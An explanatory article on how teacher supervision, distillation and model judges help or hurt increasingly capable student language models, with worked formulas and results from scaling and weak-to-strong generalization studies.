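# When outside supervision stops helping a more capable AI student

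## What does it mean for supervision to stop helping?

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to answer questions, solve problems or carry out tasks, usually with outside supervision. A larger model might write worked solutions for it to copy, people might mark which of two answers is better, or a second model might grade its results. Such supervision is often the cheapest way to improve a model. But as the model becomes more capable, the same supervision may help less and less, and in some experiments it leaves the model worse than otherwise identical training without it.

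Researchers call the model being trained the *student*. The *teacher* is the model or person that supplies outputs, labels or scores for that training, and it need not be more capable than the student. A *supervision signal* is any outside information that the student is trained to match or score well on.

### Four kinds of signal

*Distillation* trains a student to match a teacher's output, either its text or its probabilities. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might assign 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and the rest to other tokens. A student that matches these probabilities gets more information per token than one trained on ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next, such as "Canberra".

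A *label* is an answer or category that a person or model attaches to an example, such as "this review is positive" or "the solution to this equation is 4". A label may be wrong. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the teacher and student.

A *judge* is a model or person that scores or compares the student's outputs, and the score serves as a reward. Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons so that it can score any answer, or they prompt an existing language model to do the grading. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, and of one model judgement at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but can be biased in a consistent direction. In mathematics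 and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer or runs the code.

The last kind is *added guidance*, which supplements another training signal. It includes demonstrations of a solved task, hints, and scores for each step of a solution. For example, a process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, while an ordinary reward scores the answer as a whole.

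### How a signal changes the student

All training of this sort adjusts the student to lower a number called the *loss* or raise a reward. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student receives a prompt and a target answer, and the loss is high wherever the student gives the target's next token a low probability. Training raises those probabilities. If a teacher model wrote the target answers, supervised fine-tuning is a form of distillation.

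In *reinforcement learning*, the student writes its own answers, a judge or verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student practises on its own mistakes, but the scores give it little information about them. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. Reinforcement learning marks the answer as wrong but doesn't show whether the error was in the order of operations or in the sums.

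*On-policy distillation* combines reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher. The student writes the text or takes the actions, and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each step. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, copying a teacher's finished answers to watching a grandmaster reach positions that a novice never will, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade every move of one's own games. On-policy distillation can also take much less computing time. In figures Thinking Machines cites from Qwen3's developers, reinforcement learning raised a student's score on a competition mathematics test from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

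Developers seldom have to choose between a teacher and everything else. They can mix the two:

loss = (1 − a) × own loss + a × teacher loss

The student's own loss comes from its other training signal, for example the actual next token in a text. The teacher loss measures the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The number *a*, the *loss weight*, sets how strongly the teacher influences the student, from 0, where only the student's own loss counts, to 1, where only the teacher loss does. Suppose the text continues with "Canberra" and the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.7. With a weight of 0.2, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.94 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7). With a weight of 0.8, the combined loss is lowest at 0.76.

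### The benefit of a signal, and the crossover point

To find out what a signal contributes, one has to train the student twice, once with the signal and once without, on equal data and equal compute. For a student of capability *c*:

benefit(c) = score with the signal − score without the signal

The *crossover point* is the capability at which this difference reaches zero and beyond which it is negative. In an invented example, a weak student scores 40 after training without the signal and 48 after training with it, a benefit of +8. A strong student scores 80 without it and 77 with it, a benefit of −3. If the benefit fell linearly between them, the crossover would be at a score of about 69 without the signal. Two points cannot establish that the decline is linear, only that a crossover lies somewhere between 40 and 80.

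Whether the signal appears to help depends on the baseline. Suppose the strong student scored 70 before training and 77 after training with the signal. Its developer, who never trained it without the signal, concludes that the signal works. But training without the signal would have raised the score to 80, so using it lowered the final score by 3 points.

An "equal compute" comparison also depends on whether the compute used to train the teacher counts. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They concluded that distillation can be more efficient than ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, but that ordinary training is better when a developer would have to train a teacher for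 just one student.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained students of four sizes on 50 billion tokens each, with and without a teacher, using the same data order and random seed. One of their teachers had 0.7 billion parameters and had also seen 50 billion tokens. The table shows this teacher's benefit as a percentage of the score without a teacher, at the best loss weight they tried. Positive numbers are always improvements.

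| Measure | 0.7B student | 1.7B student | 3.8B student | 8.0B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text like the training data | +0.1% | −0.3% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Predicting other kinds of text | +0.5% | +1.6% | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | +1.3% | +0.7% | +0.3% | −0.3% |

The crossover point depends on the measure as well as the teacher. With the same teacher and the same set of students, it comes between 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters on text like the training data, and the harm then grows steadily. On the benchmarks it comes between 3.8 and 8 billion, though the −0.3% effect is small and Lu and Liu describe this measure as their noisiest. On other kinds of text there is no crossover.

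The crossover also depends on the loss weight. Lu and Liu tried six weights, from 0.2 to 1.0, and every negative number in the table comes from the lowest. If they had also allowed a weight of zero, no benefit could have been negative, because a weight of zero is the same as training without the teacher. A developer who can tune the weight freely, and has a trustworthy measure to tune it by, can therefore avoid the harm. The crossover matters when the weight is fixed, or when the supervision signal distorts the only available measure.

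A benefit that shrinks as models grow does not necessarily turn into a harm. *Antares* (2026), a report on models that locate security flaws in code, compares fine-tuning with and without an extra training objective meant to teach the model how a computer terminal behaves. On a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right files, the extra objective raised a model of 350 million parameters from 0.021 to 0.108, one of 1 billion from 0.151 to 0.188, and one of 3 billion from 0.164 to 0.198. The smallest model's score rose about fivefold, while the largest model's rose about 21%. The absolute gains were 0.087, 0.037 and 0.034, which looks more like levelling off than a steady decline towards harm. The shrinking percentage gains are therefore not good evidence that the objective would hurt larger models.

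### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that supervision has stopped helping, they may mean that the signal adds nothing, so the only loss is the effort of supplying it. Busbridge and colleagues report something close to this. Given enough data or compute, distillation reached no lower prediction error than ordinary training, though its advantage lasted to larger budgets for larger students.

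They may also mean that the signal is worse than no signal, as for the invented student that ends at 77 but could have reached 80 without it. This is a stronger claim, and only a comparison run without the signal can support it.

Or they may mean that the student has fallen below its own earlier peak. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a small model on simulated household tasks, where its teacher succeeded 68.9% of the time. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. A developer would have done better to stop at the peak, since further distillation lowered the student's success rate by about 9 points. Even so, the finished student was 57 points above its start and almost 5 above its teacher. These figures include no run without the teacher, so we can't tell from them whether distillation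 as a whole was better or worse than training without it.

The household student also differs from the students in the table because it is a single model that grew more capable during one run, whereas Lu and Liu compared separate models of different sizes. Their larger models had more capacity from the start, and all four students had equal exposure to the teacher. A student late in its run has the same capacity as at the start, but it has already absorbed much of what the teacher had to offer, and part of its skill came from the teacher's signal. A crossover as model size increases is therefore weak evidence for a crossover during a single run, and vice versa. To measure the signal's benefit within a run, one would copy the student at some stage and continue training one copy with the signal and the other without it.

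### Why equal skill is not the crossover

A signal doesn't necessarily stop helping when the student catches up with its teacher, though we might expect a student that copies a worse model to become worse. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. They expect direct copying to hold the student at the teacher's level and erode abilities it already has.

Researchers have improved a student model using two helper models that both performed worse than it did. The student, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, while the helpers averaged 14.9% and 1.7%. Training moved the student toward its own original predictions plus the difference between the two helpers' predictions, and its average rose to 23.0%. This 6-point gain is measured against the student before training, so it is not a benefit in the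 strict sense, but matching either helper's score would have made the student worse. More broadly, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

Lu and Liu ran the strict comparison for plainer distillation. They gave a student of 1.7 billion parameters a teacher of the same size and with the same amount of training, different only in its random seed. Benchmark accuracy was 1.5% higher than without the teacher. A smaller, less trained teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, still added 1.3%. Both results used a loss weight of 0.2, so most of the training signal still came from the text itself. If a teacher stopped helping and began to hurt once the student matched it, the equal teacher should have added nothing and the weaker one should have lowered accuracy.

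Even a teacher far stronger than its student may not help much. Making a teacher stronger can eventually make its student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap, and even a good teacher's contribution depends on how training uses it. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a teacher that averaged 43.95% on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with a verifier and no teacher brought the student to 25.67%. Adding an ordinary teacher-matching loss brought it to 26.14%. When the same teacher was instead used only to redistribute credit among the steps of each answer, while the verifier still judged the whole answer, the student reached 29.25%.

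*Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) concludes that a teacher's own score does not establish how useful its guidance will be to a stronger student. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) go further, saying that a teacher can provide useful supervision even if the student should not end up matching it. They argue that matching the teacher can help a student that is still behind, but can also suppress good solutions the teacher would not have chosen. Which effect is larger depends on where the teacher and the student each make errors, which a comparison of their overall scores does not show.

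## Why would a signal that helps a weak student hurt a strong one?

A teacher's signal moves a student's answers towards the teacher's. This helps a student that would have been badly wrong on its own, even if the teacher is only roughly right. A student that would have been nearly right has little to gain, and it picks up some of the teacher's mistakes.

### Averaging a student with its teacher

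Suppose a student has to estimate a number, such as the probability that the next word is "Canberra". Without the teacher, its estimates have a mean squared error of *v*: the gap between estimate and truth, squared and averaged over many cases. The teacher's estimates have a mean squared error of *m*. Training with the teacher leaves the student with a mixture that puts weight *w* on the teacher's estimate and 1 − *w* on its own. If the two sets of errors are independent, and at least one of them averages to zero, then

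combined error = (1 − w)²v + w²m

The term in *v* is the student's remaining error, and the term in *m* is the error it picks up from the teacher. A very small weight always helps here, because it cuts the student's own error by about 2wv and adds only w²m. The combined error is lowest at w = v/(v + m), where it is below both *v* and *m*. It then rises, reaching *v* again at w = 2v/(v + m), so the teacher helps at any weight below that value and hurts at any weight above it.

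With a teacher at m = 0.04 and a fixed weight of 0.5, a weak student with v = 0.09 ends with an error of 0.0325, about a third of its original error. A strong student with v = 0.01, given the same teacher and weight, ends with an error of 0.0125, which is 25% higher than without the teacher.

For a fixed weight, the crossover comes at v = wm/(2 − w):

| Weight on the teacher | Student's error at the crossover, as a share of the teacher's | The same, when m = 0.04 |
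|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.0044 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.0133 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.0267 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.0400 |

If the student copies the teacher outright, a weight of 1, the teacher's signal stops helping once the two are equally skilled. At lower weights, a student can be stronger than its teacher and still gain. The strong student above was hurt by a weight of 0.5, but a weight of 0.2 would lower its error from 0.01 to 0.008.

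In linear regression, a student trained on a mix of the two losses learns exactly the weighted average of what it would have learned from each source. In a neural network, training on one example also changes the answers to others, so the formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. When answers are simply right or wrong, the trade-off is between the student's mistakes that the teacher corrects and the correct answers that it turns into mistakes.

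### When student and teacher make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption. Let *r* be the correlation between the student's errors and the teacher's, calculated so that a bias they share counts towards it. The combined error gains a third term:

combined error = (1 − w)²v + w²m + 2w(1 − w)r√(vm)

A small weight now removes about 2wv of the student's own error and adds about 2wr√(vm), so it helps only if r is below √(v/m). A student with a larger error than its teacher always meets this condition, because √(v/m) is then above 1. For the strong student, with v = 0.01 and m = 0.04, the limit is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.3, the best weight drops from 0.2 to about 0.11 and the reduction in error shrinks from 20% to about 4%. If the correlation is above 0.5, the best weight is zero.

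Measured correlations between models' errors are often in this range or above it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models answering Fermi questions, which require rough estimates of quantities. The average errors of two models on the same question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three models forecasting 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some shared error is unavoidable in forecasting, though, because nobody could have predicted some of the outcomes.

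The correlations are lower for answers that are right or wrong. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models on two sets of benchmark questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

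At a correlation of 0.46, giving the teacher a small weight would stop helping once the student's squared error fell below about a fifth of the teacher's. At 0.77, the average in the forecasting data, the threshold would be about three-fifths. I would not rely on these conversions, because correlations between right-or-wrong answers don't translate directly into correlations between numerical errors. The measurements also compare finished models, whereas a student that is still learning from a teacher may already have picked up some of the teacher's mistakes.

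Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their measure of similarity is zero when two models agree only as often as chance would produce given their accuracies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on two public leaderboards. On one of them, Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%.

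Both results mostly concern pairs of capable models, and a student outgrowing a weak teacher is a different case. Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement on wrong answers varies with each model's accuracy. With a partner of average accuracy, a model one standard deviation more accurate shared its partner's wrong answers about 5.5 percentage points more often on Helm and 1.4 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. With a partner one standard deviation below average, their estimates imply a rise of about 3 points on Helm and a slight fall on Hugging Face. Growing similarity is therefore a worry mainly when student and teacher are both strong, and a student that far surpasses a weak teacher may not come to share many more of its errors.

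Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that strong students gained less from a weak model's labels when the two models' errors overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher. They did not vary the overlap by itself, so the result does not establish that overlap caused the smaller gains.

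Choosing a teacher from another model family is an obvious remedy, but it may not buy much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors correlate at ρ, the rate is

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that err on 10% and 5% of false claims will both err on 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and on 5% at most. Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, models from different families also had a lower correlation but shared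 slightly more errors. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation. Likewise, a teacher with unusual errors is not a good choice if it also makes more of them.

Overlapping errors could also explain why Lu and Liu saw harm so early. If the errors were independent, a teacher at their lowest loss weight, 0.2, would start to hurt the student once the student's squared error fell below a ninth (11%) of the teacher's. That threshold rises to 39% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 85% at 0.9. On text like the training data, their teacher already harmed a student about twice its size. That student's squared error is unlikely to have been as low as a ninth of the teacher's, but two models that learned from similar text could easily share most of their mistakes. Lu and Liu did not report the correlation, so this explanation is a guess.

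### Why more examples remove random error but not bias

Two teachers might label film reviews as positive or negative and each get 10% of them wrong. One makes mistakes at random, while the other marks every review containing "not bad" as negative. The random mistakes have no consistent direction, so a student looking for a pattern across thousands of reviews still finds the correct one. The second teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, so more labels from this teacher give the student more evidence for the wrong rule.

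The same difference appears when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. Averaging its answers cancels the variation between them but leaves the error they share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* estimates that thirty answers from one model are typically worth only 1.08 independent answers, and that thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65.

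Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculated exactly how this plays out in linear regression. A student sees *n* examples, each described by *d* predictors, and has to learn how the predictors determine an outcome. It can learn from real outcomes, which scatter around the true rule with variance s². Or it can learn from a teacher's targets, which scatter with variance t² around a slightly wrong rule. *B* is the mean squared error of that wrong rule, the teacher's systematic error. The student's expected errors are

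error from outcomes = s²d/(n − d − 1)

error from teacher targets = B + t²d/(n − d − 1)

The noise terms shrink towards zero as *n* grows, but *B* stays. If the teacher's targets are less noisy than the outcomes, they give the better student only below

n = d + 1 + d(s² − t²)/B

With 100 predictors, s² = 1, t² = 0.2 and B = 0.01, the crossover is at 8,101 examples:

| Examples | Error after learning from outcomes | Error after learning from the teacher |
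|---|---|---|
| 1,101 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| 8,101 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 80,101 | 0.00125 | 0.01025 |

The teacher's cleaner targets cut the error by 70% when there is little data, but with ten times the crossover amount of data, the teacher-trained student is about eight times worse. It would still look excellent to anyone who checked it against the teacher, because it shares the teacher's bias.

The table compares relying entirely on the teacher with not using it at all. At the crossover, an equal mixture would halve the error to 0.00625, provided the two kinds of noise are independent. The best weight on the teacher then declines as data accumulate, to about 0.11 at 80,101 examples. In this case, a developer who leaves the weight at 1 passes the crossover without any warning, but can avoid reaching it by steadily lowering the weight.

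The formulas assume that the true rule is linear and that predictors and noise follow a normal distribution. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated predictors with more extreme values, the outcome-trained student's error was 35% above the formula's value with 12 examples and 5 predictors, but only 7% above it with 95 examples.

They also tested the idea on consumer complaints about credit cards, where a model has to predict whether the company will pay the customer. The teacher was a simple statistical model fitted to complaints from 2015 to 2018. Two copies of a small language model then each learned from 64,000 later complaints, one using the teacher's probabilities and the other using what the companies did. All three models were given an error score that counts a missed payment four times as heavily as an unnecessary review, so lower is better. Per 1,000 complaints, the teacher scored 90.0,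 the student trained on its probabilities scored 89.6, and the student trained on outcomes scored 82.7.

This fits the formula, with some reservations. The teacher-trained student did improve on its teacher in mean squared error, and the gap between the two students was too small to be sure of after one training run each. The outcome-trained student also had more recent information about the companies' behaviour, so some of the teacher's apparent bias may have come from outdated information.

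### Early gains, then a ceiling

In the regression, the student inherits all of the teacher's systematic error because it can represent all of that error. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) sets out conditions under which a student instead corrects mistakes that the teacher makes consistently. For example, a teacher might label any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. It would get "an incredible waste of money" wrong but "a horrible waste of money" right. A student that treats the two phrases as very similar cannot easily copy the mistake on the first without making a new mistake on the second.

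The proof needs two main assumptions. Wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion, and the student must usually give neighbouring examples the same label. The teacher must also be right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class. A student that only counts words can fail to meet these assumptions, since it can learn the "incredible" rule exactly and correct none of the teacher's mistakes.

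More capability could therefore help or hurt. Better representations can make a teacher's crude mistakes harder to copy, but a student with more capacity can also reproduce errors that a simpler one could not express. Sudjianto and Burakov give a small example of the second effect, in which a student limited to three of five predictors inherited a bias of 0.075 from a teacher whose full bias was 0.238. The rest of the teacher's bias reached the student only as noise, though the missing predictors gave it a separate error of 0.08.

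Imitating a teacher also limits how far a student can surpass it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's advantage over its teacher is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the teacher's labels works by reducing that disagreement, so a student that matched its teacher completely would have no advantage.

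Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed the student through training. In their model, the truth and the teacher are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the student's error is its squared distance from the true direction. After *T* training steps, apart from a remainder that vanishes in high dimensions, the expected error is at most

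kᵀ × D₀ + (1 − kᵀ) × D∞

Here *k* is slightly below 1, D₀ is the bound at the start and D∞ is the bound after long training. If D₀ is 0.6 and D∞ is 0.1, the bound falls to 0.35 when kᵀ is 0.5 and to 0.15 when kᵀ is 0.1, but never below 0.1. A lower learning rate reduces the part of D∞ that comes from random variation between training steps. The other part grows with the square of the teacher's bias, and neither a lower learning rate nor more steps will remove it.

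The result requires pretraining to have already brought the student close to the truth, which Yao and colleagues model by starting the student along the direction in which the data vary most. Without pretraining, a student facing a sufficiently hard task in this model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. The result also requires a low learning rate and a teacher that is better than chance, with a bias small enough that the pull towards the truth outweighs it. The inputs follow a normal distribution with one dominant direction, and each training step uses a fresh example.

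The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it cannot be used to predict how the error changes below that limit. In simulations, well-prepared students quickly overtook the teacher, levelled off and then slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level. Results with real language models were partly similar. As pretraining progressed, students trained on weak labels went from worse than their teachers to better, then fluctuated around a plateau.

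Limiting the number of teacher-labelled examples, like stopping early, can keep a student from copying everything. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear students that train to completion and have exactly the teacher's capacity. Such a student becomes an exact copy of the teacher once it has at least as many examples as parameters. With fewer examples, it copies only part of what the teacher learned, and it can outperform the teacher if that part contains more of the truth than of the error. With too few, it copies too little of the truth as well as the error. This works only if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the useful number of examples depends on how uneven that variation is and how noisy the teacher's own training data were.

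All of these results compare the student with its teacher, not with the same student trained without a teacher. The ceiling does harm only when another available source of information, such as real outcomes, would have made the student more capable.

### Predictions to test

If the averaging model is right, the crossover should move with the loss weight. Raising the weight should make the same teacher harmful to weaker students, and lowering it should keep the teacher useful to stronger ones. If the crossover stayed at equal skill at every weight, that would be strong evidence against the model.

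If two teachers are equally accurate, the one whose mistakes are more like the student's should stop helping sooner. Adding more teachers should help only to the extent that their biases differ.

When a student outgrows its teacher should also depend on what other signal it has. This should happen earlier for a student with plentiful correct outcomes to learn from than for one whose outcomes are few or noisy. A student that has only the teacher's labels may stop improving or get worse after its peak, but in that case the labels aren't displacing a better signal.

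The regression formula also predicts which repairs to a teacher are worth making. In the example with a crossover at 8,101 examples, removing all the random noise from the teacher's targets would move the crossover only to 10,101, while halving the systematic error would move it to 16,101.

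## How does the value of distillation change with teacher and student strength?

More parameters or more training text can make either a student or a teacher stronger, but these changes do not all affect the value of distillation in the same way. The clearest evidence comes from pretraining, where researchers can train dozens of teachers and students on similar text and vary one thing at a time.

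### A formula for the distilled student

Busbridge and colleagues fitted one formula to 73 ordinary training runs and another to 697 distillation runs, all on English web text. The distillation runs used pure distillation, with a loss weight of 1. The formulas predict a model's loss on new text. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to 13.5%.

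With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, ordinary training reaches a loss of

S = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

The 1.22 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The two fractions are the penalties for limited size and limited data. If the same student instead learns from a teacher whose own loss is *T*, then

distilled loss = T + T^(−2.55) × [1 + (T/(1.315 × S))^11.1]^(−47) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

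Everything after the first *T* measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last factor again reflects limited size and data. T^(−2.55) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. The factor in square brackets compares the teacher with *S*, the loss the student could have reached alone. It is near 1 when the teacher is much stronger than the student and near 0 when the student is much stronger.

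A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, would reach a loss of 2.37 without a teacher. With a teacher whose loss is 2.20, the three factors are 0.134, 0.387 and 2.26. Adding their product, 0.117, to the teacher's loss gives a student loss of 2.32. With a teacher whose loss is 2.00, the student reaches 2.28. Lowering the teacher's loss by 0.20 therefore lowers the student's by only 0.04.

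As *N* and *D* grow, the last factor shrinks to zero and the distilled loss approaches *T*. A very capable student with plenty of data therefore ends up at its teacher's level, whereas ordinary training would have lowered its loss towards 1.22, so ordinary training eventually overtakes distillation from any fixed teacher. With unlimited data, distillation only matches ordinary training, even if each student has its ideal teacher.

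Because all its factors are positive, the formula never predicts that a student will beat its teacher. Some students did, when they were larger than their teachers and the teachers had at most 2.72 billion parameters. With enough distillation data, however, these students' loss rose back to the teacher's, so the formula describes the end state better than the temporary advantage.

### Why larger students can gain more

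The table below applies the two formulas to three sizes of student. The weaker teacher has a loss of 2.20, roughly what ordinary training reaches with 2.4 billion parameters and 48 billion tokens. The stronger teacher has a loss of 2.00, which corresponds to 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion tokens. A positive benefit means distillation gives the lower loss.

| Student | Training tokens | Loss without a teacher | Benefit of the weaker teacher | Benefit of the stronger teacher |
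|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20B | 2.37 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| 3B | 20B | 2.27 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 10B | 20B | 2.19 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| 1B | 100B | 2.24 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| 3B | 100B | 2.12 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| 10B | 100B | 2.02 | −0.18 | −0.01 |

The formulas have errors of up to about 1%, or 0.02 at these losses, so the smallest entries are effectively ties, but the overall pattern is clearer. With the weaker teacher and 20 billion tokens, the crossover falls between 3 and 10 billion parameters. With the stronger teacher, there is no crossover in that range, and all three students gain about equally. With 100 billion tokens, every student gains less from either teacher.

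The experiments show the same dependence on the teacher. In one set of runs by Busbridge and colleagues, a student with 198 million parameters did better with distillation than with ordinary training for every teacher they tried. A student with 1.82 billion parameters did better only when its teacher was trained on the largest budget.

This seems to conflict with their finding that larger students keep benefiting from distillation up to larger compute budgets, so that at a given budget a larger student is more likely to benefit. But that comparison gives each student the teacher that suits it best, which for a large student is usually a stronger one. At equal compute, a student ten times larger also sees only about a tenth as many tokens, so it is further from its best possible performance, and a good teacher helps it approach that faster.

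Distillation can save a lot of compute. A student with 500 million parameters needed about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training to reach a loss of 2.4, and one with 10 billion parameters needed about half to reach 2.2. The paper says these figures count the compute used to train the teacher, but elsewhere it finds no savings when that compute is counted, so the figures make sense only if the teacher already exists.

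Stronger students need teachers less if they became stronger through more training, or if the teacher stays the same. This does not always hold if the student is stronger because it is larger and its developer can also get a better teacher.

### Weaker, equal and stronger teachers

Lu and Liu varied the teacher more widely, training 24 teachers across four sizes and six amounts of training data. They paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows six of these teachers, with percentage benefits again given at the best loss weight for each measure.

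| Teacher | Text like the training data | Other kinds of text | 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B tokens | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens (equal) | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 30B tokens | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 300B tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The weakest teacher made the student worse on every measure, even at the lowest weight. The next weakest made the student worse at predicting text but raised its average benchmark accuracy, which was about 40%, by only half a percentage point (a relative gain of 1.3%). The teacher equal to the student helped on all three measures. Most of the stronger teachers helped more, but the strongest did not produce the best benchmark results.

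Their experiment with four sizes of student, in which the smallest teacher came to harm the larger students on two of the three measures, looks different with the largest teacher, which had 8 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens:

| Measure | 0.7B student | 1.7B student | 3.8B student | 8.0B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | +2.8% | +3.9% | +2.8% | +0.8% |
| Other kinds of text | +5.3% | +7.3% | +6.2% | +7.1% |
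| 15 benchmarks | +1.9% | +3.2% | +3.0% | +3.1% |

The largest student matched its teacher and had little to gain on familiar text, but it gained more than the smallest student did on the other two measures. Whether the gains from distillation shrink as students get larger therefore depends on which teacher the students share.

To see where the gains came from, Lu and Liu sorted about 500,000 tokens by whether the teacher and a student trained without distillation each ranked the correct token among their ten most probable. Distillation improved the student's predictions by 30–40% on the 2–5% of tokens where only the teacher did, but made them 55–65% worse on the 2–4% where only the undistilled student did. Tokens that only the teacher ranked in its top ten were more than twice as common with an 8-billion-parameter teacher as with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

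This is the trade-off between corrected and copied mistakes that the averaging model describes, but the percentages exaggerate it. The sorting selects tokens on which one undistilled model did unusually badly or unusually well, so any other model, even one trained without a teacher, would tend to do better than it did on the first group and worse on the second.

### Pure and mixed distillation

The two studies seem to disagree about weak teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student of substantial size needed a strong teacher to beat ordinary training, while Lu and Liu got gains from an equal teacher and some gains from weaker ones. Most of this difference comes from the loss weight. Lu and Liu also ran every pair at a weight of 1, which is how the other team trained its students. These are the benefits on text like the training data, for the student with 1.7 billion parameters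 and teachers with 50 billion tokens:

| Teacher | Best weight | Benefit at the best weight | Benefit at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 0.2 | −0.3% | −21.8% |
| 1.7B | 0.4 | +1.0% | −5.9% |
| 3.8B | 0.6 | +3.0% | +0.9% |
| 8.0B | 0.8 | +3.9% | +3.0% |

With pure distillation, the equal teacher was harmful here too, and it also lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.9%. Mixing in the actual next token made the equal teacher useful, but it made little difference with the strongest teacher.

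In Lu and Liu's results, pure distillation breaks even when the teacher's loss is about 0.15 below what the student reaches alone. For a student of the same size and training, the fitted formula gives about 0.05. The two studies used different text and model designs, so the gap between these numbers isn't surprising. Both imply that a teacher that supplies the whole signal has to be better than the student.

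Busbridge and colleagues tested other weights and found that results changed little above 0.5, except with particularly weak teachers. This pattern fits the bottom rows of the table better than the top ones. Using a weight of 1 was reasonable for studying strong teachers, but it makes their formula a poor guide to what a weak teacher can add to a mixture.

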